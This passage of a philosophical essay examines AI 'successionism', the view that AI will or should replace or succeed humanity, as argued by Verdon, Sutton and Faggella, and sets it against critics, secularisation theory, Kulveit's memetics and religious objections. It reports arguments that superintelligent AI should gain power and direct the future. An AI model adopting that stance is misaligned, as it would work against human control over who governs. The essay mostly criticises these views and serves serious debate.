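Some evidence supports the second premise. Gram for gram, a human brain gives off tens of thousands of times more heat than the Sun, and the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson based his account of rising complexity on such comparisons in *Cosmic Evolution* (2001). In total, however, the Sun dissipates about 20 trillion times as much as human civilisation, without any intelligence. Intelligence can also reduce dissipation. Verdon's own company, for example, hopes to sell chips that do the same computing with far less energy. He could reply that people use more of something when it becomes cheaper, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed of coal in 1865, which is probably true of computing.

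The notes are also inconsistent about what free energy is converted into. Verdon first describes matter converting it "to more entropy", but when he discusses the "will of the universe", he describes civilisations converting it "to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, but utility means usefulness to someone, and thermodynamic formulas don't specify whom.

### From "tends" to "should"

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth doesn't follow from them, which is Hume's point about "is" and "ought". To close the gap, Verdon needs a further premise, that whatever the universe tends towards is good, and a reason to believe it. A reader who commented beneath the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to return her nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the science, but that doesn't justify refusing treatment.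 The second law of thermodynamics also points, in the very long run, to a universe with no free energy left, and Verdon doesn't ask people to hasten that outcome.

Verdon's appeal to evolution has the same problem. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate set by its variation in fitness, and takes it as a reason to leave markets and technology alone. But "fitness" in biology means success in leaving descendants, so bacteria that resist every antibiotic are very fit.

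T. H. Huxley, Darwin's defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, gave the classic reply to this sort of ethics in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He pointed out that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He thought evolution might explain how people acquired both good and bad tendencies, but couldn't give a reason to prefer the good ones. He concluded that a society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it.

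Some philosophers take the opposite side from Verdon on entropy. Drew Dalton's *The Matter of Evil* (2023) starts from the same tendency towards dissipation and concludes that we have a moral duty to resist it. Luciano Floridi's information ethics has a rule against causing entropy, although he means the destruction of information and of things made of information, not the physical quantity. Dalton is no better able than Verdon to derive a duty from a physical law. But if both can appeal to the same law for opposite duties, their values must come from somewhere else.

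England has not encouraged anyone to look for values in his equations, and the 2013 paper contains no ethics. After Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017) included a fictional version of him in a plot about physics and God, England, an observant Jew, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that physics cannot address everything people need to say about human life. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Big Picture* (2016) that rising entropy explains much about life, but he maintains that nobody can derive "ought" from "is".

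Verdon has a better argument available, which the notes nearly make. Life and intelligence are a rare state of matter, and most free energy lies beyond our planet, so anyone who wants that state to last should want minds that can live elsewhere. This argument starts from something people want rather than from the will of the universe, so Hume's objection doesn't apply to it. But people who start from wanting their grandchildren to live, or their species to survive, can reach different conclusions about what to do.

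It is also unclear why an inevitable outcome would need a movement behind it. Marxists faced the same question about the revolution, and two of their answers apply here. One is that an outcome can be inevitable because of what people will do, including the people campaigning for it. The other is Marx's claim that a society which understood its direction could shorten the birth pangs. Both answers are coherent, so the question doesn't refute e/acc. But shortening the wait is only worthwhile if the outcome is good, so the argument still depends on its fourth premise.

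### Will conscious minds win?

Verdon considers that more intelligence might not be good, because a superintelligence could be a "zombie" that isn't conscious and so can't enjoy anything. He tells readers not to worry, saying that zombies will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious minds.

Philosophers usually define a zombie as a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. Two beings that behave identically will compete equally well, so on that definition Verdon is wrong that conscious minds would beat zombies. He may only mean a highly intelligent machine without consciousness, but elsewhere in the notes he says that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. If so, there would be no highly intelligent zombies to beat. If consciousness does not appear by itself, competition will favor the abilities it gives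 a mind, and a machine might achieve those more efficiently some other way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he imagined competition gradually eliminating everything that makes minds worth having, including consciousness.

Nobody knows which of these is right, but Verdon's ethics relies heavily on the claim. Christians trust that providence, God's care for the course of history, will make things turn out well in the end. In e/acc, selection plays the same role and is supposed to ensure that the minds that win are also the ones worth having. Faggella takes a more careful position than Verdon, who has dropped the condition that the successors be conscious. The subtitle of *Martin Rees*, Faggella's interview with the British cosmologist, is "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

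### Sutton's four steps

Sutton gives his argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
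4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four steps.

None of these steps depends on thermodynamics or a cosmic will. The first is true today, but countries without a common view have still agreed to give up particular things, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton's defenders could answer that AI is far more profitable than refrigerants and that a single holdout might be enough to defeat an agreement. The second and third steps are forecasts about research. The fourth is the weakest, since the cleverest people seldom hold the most power. Politicians decide whether to use the atom bomb that physicists designed, for example. But differences in intelligence within one species are small. The gap between humans and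 other animals may be a better comparison, and it did give humans power over them.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is broader than it sounds. Sutton's definition of succession includes a world run by augmented humans, which many people who dread replacement would settle for.

After making the forecast, Sutton asks Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it at will. He thinks we should be proud to bring about such a transition.

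But being later doesn't make a stage better. Stars came after dust, and this was good for nobody until beings existed who could benefit. Sutton's phrase "the point of view of the universe" was used earlier by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that, from this point of view, one individual's good matters no more than any other's. By that principle, we must count the good of every person who stands to lose from a succession, but Sutton considers the stages and overlooks the people.

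Sutton doesn't claim that the pride follows from the forecast. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, since Nazis were human and nobody would be content to hand them the future for that reason. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, that he is therefore open to change, and that people should avoid feeling entitled to rule because they were here first. He also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position, since most of the people whom an inevitable succession would displace have not volunteered.

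Sutton has elsewhere come closer to saying that the less intelligent should accept losing. According to Slashdot's excerpt from the *Wall Street Journal* essay, he had asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. Even if he is right, people who object to their own deaths are not usually concerned about their DNA. Hardly anyone applies the principle among humans either, by holding that less intelligent people should give up their property to more intelligent people.

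Sutton gave a different reason in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He said biological extinction is not the point, because our understanding and our consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told the magazine that people who want this are playing dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this should be a crime. Sutton's reason at least concerns something of value, but it depends on the machines being conscious, which his four steps do nothing to establish.

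### Faggella's argument from value

Faggella makes consciousness a condition instead of assuming it. His argument compares us with horseshoe crabs:

1. Humans can reach higher goods than horseshoe crabs can, such as love, science and music.
2. There is no reason to think that human goods are the highest possible.
3. An AI might reach goods as far above ours as ours are above the crab's.
4. Higher goods matter more, whatever kind of being has them.
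5. So people should want such an AI to exist, and to take over the direction of the future.

In his own writing, Faggella stresses two traits that would make a successor worthy, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for a system making and maintaining itself, and he extends it to include the continual creation of new powers. He calls the whole stock of such powers "potentia", a word he takes from Spinoza. In conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), he discussed the traits he hopes for and succession scenarios to avoid.

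Evolution only illustrates Faggella's argument. His premises would be just as plausible if England's formula were wrong and superintelligence were centuries away. The is-ought objection doesn't apply to his argument, because his first and fourth premises are already claims about value, but he does have to defend a theory of value.

The first premise raises the question of who can judge. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Nobody knows both human goods and a superintelligence's. Faggella can reply that a crab couldn't have judged human goods either, and that this was no reason for humans not to exist. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, Vaccari (2019) raises a similar objection to the argument that people should become posthuman because posthumans would enjoy greater goods. He says the argument needs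 a universal standard of value and can't provide one, which leaves posthumanity without moral force. That seems too strong. People can see that a life with less pain and more understanding would be better even if they lack a complete theory of value, but they should be less confident as the goods become stranger.

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams would have rejected the fourth premise. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. They matter to us, and ours is the only point of view we have. He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would go better without us. He thought that anyone who responded by weighing the aliens' case would miss the real question, which is whose side they are on.

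Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who wrote *The AI Mirror* (2024), objects on different grounds. She holds that morality grows out of a particular form of life, and that humans are social, vulnerable animals who depend on one another. She thinks people misunderstand morality if they imagine a pure, universal version of it at which a very different creature might outdo us.

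Impartialists, who think that the same good counts equally whoever has it, accuse Williams of speciesism, as Page accused Musk. Racists, after all, also ask whose side people are on. Williams replied that racists generally feel obliged to support "he's one of us" with false claims about the other race, whereas "she's a human being" needs no such support. This describes how people argue but doesn't quite show that they are right. Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that caring only about humans and other creatures of the Earth may resemble the selfishness of a person who cares only about their own interests. If a machine can suffer or be happy, it is hard to see why this should count for nothing, and Williams's loyalty to humans would permit a good deal of cruelty to it.

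But impartiality supports only the first half of Faggella's conclusion, that a mind with very great goods would be worth having. The second half, that it should take charge, is a claim about who should govern. Enjoying Beethoven more than the neighbours do doesn't give someone a better claim to be mayor. Forethought, a research organisation, offers the right kind of argument when it recommends handing off to AIs that reflect on moral questions, on the grounds that they are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people. This argument is about how well AIs would decide, so it would hold even if they enjoyed nothing.

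An impartial judge must also count the people already here, who have goods of their own and mostly want to keep them. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 400 million years, and they did not have to disappear for higher goods to arise. But drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of them each year and drain part of their blood to test vaccines for contamination.

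## Does a religious shape count against a view?

Calling a view religious can be a description or an accusation. As a description, the comparison helps explain why people find the view attractive and what they hope to get from it. Van Geuns, in The Immanent Frame, wants to use it only this way, and calls secular religion "not a gotcha but a guidepost". The accusation also needs the premise that a belief with a religious shape or ancestry is less likely to be true. Philosophers were arguing about a broader version of that premise long before anyone applied it to AI.

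### Löwith and Blumenberg

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology in secular form. In his account, the ancient Greeks mostly thought that events moved in cycles, while Jews and Christians expected history to reach a fulfilment because God had promised one. Hegel, Marx and other modern thinkers kept this expectation but dropped the God who had guaranteed it. If Löwith is right, believers in progress hold a conclusion without the premise that used to support it.

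In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983, first published in German in the 1960s), Hans Blumenberg objected to the word "secularisation" because it once meant the seizure of Church property, and so suggests that modern people are holding stolen goods. Anyone who alleges a theft should be able to identify the goods and show that the Church owned them and that somebody took them. Blumenberg thought that Löwith couldn't do this, because progress and eschatology are different ideas. Christians expected God to break into history from outside and end it, whereas believers in progress expect people to improve things gradually from within. They learned to expect this from sciences such as astronomy, in which each generation builds on earlier observations.

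Blumenberg did see a connection between Christianity and the idea of progress. Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for, and they kept asking after they stopped believing its answer. They stretched the modest idea of progress until it seemed to answer the question. He called this "reoccupation" because a new idea moves into a position that an old one has left empty. The new idea may be sound for its original purpose and still be unable to answer the question it inherits.

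Some scholars still side with Löwith. Tomasz Detlaf, in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, defends him against the charge of treating eschatology as a fixed substance that passes from one owner to the next. Juan Torbidoni (2020) argues that Blumenberg failed to notice that he and Löwith were arguing on different levels.

Blumenberg's account is more useful for judging successionists because it separates the part of a view that has its own evidence from the part that fills a gap. Sutton's forecast that researchers will reach superintelligence depends on evidence about research. His four stages of the universe, from dust to designed beings, address the separate question of what cosmic history amounts to, and the forecast does not depend on them. Verdon similarly goes beyond the evidence for natural selection when he relies on it to guarantee that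 the winners will be worth having.

### Apocalypse and extinction

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan brings this dispute to AI in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who believed that technological civilisation was building a kind of planetary brain, and that intelligence could outlast the dying Earth only by leaving human flesh behind. Teilhard wrote that this would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and compared the posthuman to a tumour that buds off from humanity and takes its place. He was therefore teaching an openly theological form of successionism about a century ago.

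Moynihan finds older versions too. The Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, is closely related to *telos*, "end", and some Christian mystics expected the perfection of mind to obliterate everything human. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit reportedly thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. Moynihan calls them the accelerationists of their day. Historians have doubts about the Brethren because much of the evidence comes from their persecutors.

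Like Blumenberg, Moynihan doesn't think that such a history makes an idea illegitimate. He looks instead for places where people expect too much of the idea. His example is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote with great feeling that the eventual death of the universe seems to cancel all human effort. According to Moynihan, a person feels cheated of eternity only if part of them still expected it. Successionists who say that our efforts will have been pointless unless intelligence fills the cosmos may be making the same mistake. Someone can want minds to spread to other stars without thinking that a finite history is worthless. Moynihan suspects that he overreached in this way himself at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction.

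He also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, which comparisons with religion tend to blur. An apocalypse completes the moral order, so that history finally makes sense. In extinction, the only creatures who cared about right and wrong disappear, so the moral order ends while the physical universe continues. The idea of extinction is modern, since it assumes a universe with no tendency of its own to realise our values.

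Successionists predict what a biologist would call extinction, but give it the meaning of an apocalypse. Whether it would be an extinction or an apocalypse depends on the successors. If they are conscious and care about things, the moral order continues in some form, though not for us. If they feel nothing, the same events are an extinction in Moynihan's sense, and nobody is left to notice the mistake. Faggella addresses this danger by insisting that the successors be conscious.

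### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The Big Bang theory's resemblance to Genesis, for example, was no guide to whether the theory was true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind, and most astronomers came to accept that there had been a Big Bang.

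Origins do matter if people would hold a belief whether or not it were true. Suppose that someone gives AI a 20 per cent chance of displacing humanity, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that most researchers at an AI company expect it to. By the rules of probability, the odds should change by this factor:

probability of such agreement if the forecast is true ÷ probability of such agreement if it is false

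If agreement is three times as likely when the forecast is true, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the estimate from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. But if the researchers would agree either way, perhaps because everyone at the company wants their work to be momentous, their agreement isn't evidence and the estimate should return to 20 per cent, not fall to zero. This kind of genealogical argument removes the support that other people's conviction seemed to give, but it doesn't affect reasons that anyone can check.

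A religious shape therefore counts against some views more than others. Sutton sets out four steps that anyone can examine, so it hardly matters why he finds them attractive. Faggella relies more on intuition when he says that a machine's goods might matter more than ours, and it is fair to ask where that intuition comes from. But it is fair to ask the same about Williams's loyalty to our side, because natural selection would have made humans favour their own kind whether or not humans matter most. Goertzel and Prisco's hope of resurrecting the dead is more open to doubt than either, because people have always wanted this and there is very little evidence that it is possible.

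Critics can also make a more respectable argument from the resemblance by pointing to the track record of similar predictions. Many people have predicted the end of the present age, often with a date, and the age has continued. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about when AI will transform everything, but a weaker reason to think it never will. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a computer beat the champion in 1997, almost thirty years late. Failed forecasts also don't show whether succession would be good.

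### Kulveit's explanation

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) gives the most developed account of why people might believe in successionism whether or not it is true. Kulveit, who works on AI safety, starts with what he calls the builder's dilemma. Most people who develop advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they keep developing it. Since almost nobody sees themselves as a villain, this creates an inner conflict. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

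People constantly recombine ideas and pass them on, and Kulveit expects combinations that relieve this conflict to spread. The ideal combination would let AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of this, and people can assemble it from existing ideas, such as contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the analogy between speciesism and racism, and Moravec's mind children. Kulveit thinks the pressure grows as powerful AI gets closer and is strongest among people socially close to those building it.

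He says he is leaving aside whether the claims are true. He does think successionist ideologies are "both false and dangerous", and he lists some arguments for this in an appendix. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might eventually be desirable, then slide to the claim that the kind we are likely to get would be good. This is a strong objection, and it doesn't depend on whether successionists have felt any inner conflict.

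The explanation is plausible as psychology, but incomplete. Kulveit acknowledges that builders more commonly reassure themselves in other ways, such as by thinking it is better if the good guys get there first. The conflict alone doesn't explain why a few of them choose successionism instead, nor does it explain the views of Teilhard, who wasn't building AI. The explanation best fits the unnamed company researcher at Faggella's New York symposium who was content for no humans to survive. A survey could compare AI engineers with programmers in other fields, but Kulveit offers quotations, which can't show how common a motive is.

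A commenter beneath Kulveit's post objected that people can tell a similar story about almost any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that worrying about AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because they feel they know a very important secret. Kulveit conceded much of this in his replies, saying that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology, and that he has similar concerns about belief in AI doom. But he doubted that rigorous reasoning accounts for much of successionism's spread. He argued that ethics is so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly anything, and that almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discusses.

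That last point supports his case better than the psychology does, because it concerns the quality of the reasons. We should treat motives as doctors treat the funding of a drug trial. If the manufacturer paid for the trial, they look harder at the data, but they don't conclude from that that the drug doesn't work.

### Objections to the TESCREAL label

The dispute over TESCREAL is partly about whether the people under the label share a faith. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label groups together people who disagree about what matters most. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. Brennan grants that the two share some unusual assumptions, including that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars,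 but compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties assume citizens should choose their leaders by voting. A name for the shared background helps outsiders, but Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the ideas as if they held them all.

Torres told Religion News Service that the disagreements between effective altruists and e/acc are "family disputes", which can be vicious even though the relatives share nearly everything else. Torres says the two groups differ about timing, but both ultimately want a civilisation that spans many galaxies. Brennan partly agrees, and remarks that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans.

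Timing matters on succession, however, because a person who would ban superintelligence and a person who would race to build it recommend opposite things to everyone now alive. The label better identifies people who would accept a posthuman future in principle, but even this use is disputed. Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, and rejects Torres's description of him as pro-extinction. Part of the disagreement is over whether an upload with someone's memories, personality and preferences would still be that person. If it would, a world of uploads might contain everyone who wanted to live. Calling that world an extinction assumes an answer to an old philosophical problem about personal identity.

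Brennan also doesn't see the word "religion" as an objection. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan is in favour of religion if the word includes a community working for a better world.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told the same news service that the label is "highly polemical" and leaves out the parts of AI's past that don't fit its story. He also accused Gebru and Torres of attacking on social media anyone who disagrees with them, which he said has discouraged serious engagement. Torres replied that the term is fairly new, that people are using it more often, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres added that anger is a reasonable response to a movement so powerful and dangerous. Angry critics can be right, so their tone is little evidence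 against the label. But the term's growing use doesn't answer Lazar's historical objection about what it leaves out.

### The same charge against AI safety

Accelerationists call their opponents religious too. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had described himself as an "AI safetyist". Advocates of AI safety overwhelmingly denounced the attack. Andreessen nonetheless blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and illustrated his post with a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson.

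The intellectual parallels are as good on this side as on the other. Moynihan compares the fear of an all-powerful machine to a late medieval worry about God. Theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished the orderly way God acts from everything God's absolute power would allow, much as researchers distinguish an aligned superintelligence from an unaligned one. Moynihan also likens the hope that an aligned AI will settle all of humanity's questions for good to the Christian millennium. He still considers the risks from AI very real.

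If a religious shape refuted a view, it would refute both the belief that AI will save us and the belief that it will kill us. The belief that AI is an ordinary technology lacks that shape, but its origin is also suspicious, because people find it comfortable to assume that the future will resemble the present. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces even the rhetoric of TESCREAL's critics to Catholic and Anglican attacks on Calvinism, though one reader asked whether the post was satire.

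Christianity Today quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that much of the enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence may be "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Religious critics would mostly agree that these impulses are misplaced.

### What religious people object to

Christianity promises immortality and an end to suffering, so Christians can hardly object to another view for promising them too. They object to where it places those hopes. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) calls it idolatry to substitute something of human making for God. It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It adds that since people made AI, people who worshipped it would be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

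The accusation fits some of these views better than others. Levandowski's church proposed to worship a machine, which is literal idolatry. Prisco likes to think of posthumans as grown-up versions of ourselves, which comes close to the self-worship the Vatican describes. Faggella is harder to accuse of worshipping humanity, since he wants something better to take over from it. No human made Verdon's "thermodynamic god", so a Christian might instead accuse him of worshipping creation rather than its creator.

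The Vatican also criticises transhumanists and posthumanists for treating the body as an obstacle, because it holds that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul. Geraci found a dualism of mind and body at the centre of Apocalyptic AI. To the extent that successionists share this dualism, their view resembles a doctrine that the Catholic Church rejects.

In *Technological Salvation?*, the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters (2025) combines the charge of idolatry with an argument that doesn't require belief in God. He takes this argument from the physicist Adam Becker, who says that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war are mainly social and political problems, which better technology won't solve. This counts against people who expect AI to rescue humanity, but not against a successionist like Sutton, who doesn't argue that it will.

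In a later article, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, Peters quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Leo accepts technology that serves a human-centred vision but rejects an outlook that "devalues human limits and promises a purely technical form of salvation". In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* (2026), Nathan Schneider considers the encyclical's reply to AI culture's "secular apocalypses" a central theme of the text.

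Two religious thinkers also debate transhumanism in Peters's article. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Judaism, calls it a "false messianism" and a programme for making humanity obsolete. Arvin Gouw, a Christian thinker and medical researcher, agrees with the warning about false messiahs but says she conflates different things, since an AI that helps diagnose cancer isn't replacing anyone. He adds that she makes destruction sound almost as inevitable as transhumanists make progress sound. Gouw bases his idea of true human nature on Christ rather than on present biology, so he expects God to transform humanity and thinks technology might play some part.

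Mormon transhumanists go further in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Artificial General Intelligence*. They cite a Latter-day Saint scripture, "the glory of God is intelligence", and conclude that making new minds would continue God's creative work rather than rebel against it. But they measure godhood by the capacity to raise others to the same glory, and they regard power without compassion as the devil's error, so a machine that displaced people and left them behind would not meet their standard, however intelligent it was.

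Prisco belongs to the association, although he has never been a Mormon. In *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 15* (2024), he calls cosmism one of several names for his "personal religion". This religion has no supernatural element, but it has a God, a superintelligent "cosmic operating system", and he chooses to stress what it has in common with traditional religions. In *Robotheism?* (2025), he expects AI to develop abilities that people "could only call divine", but he calls the belief that today's chatbots are already divine a delusion.
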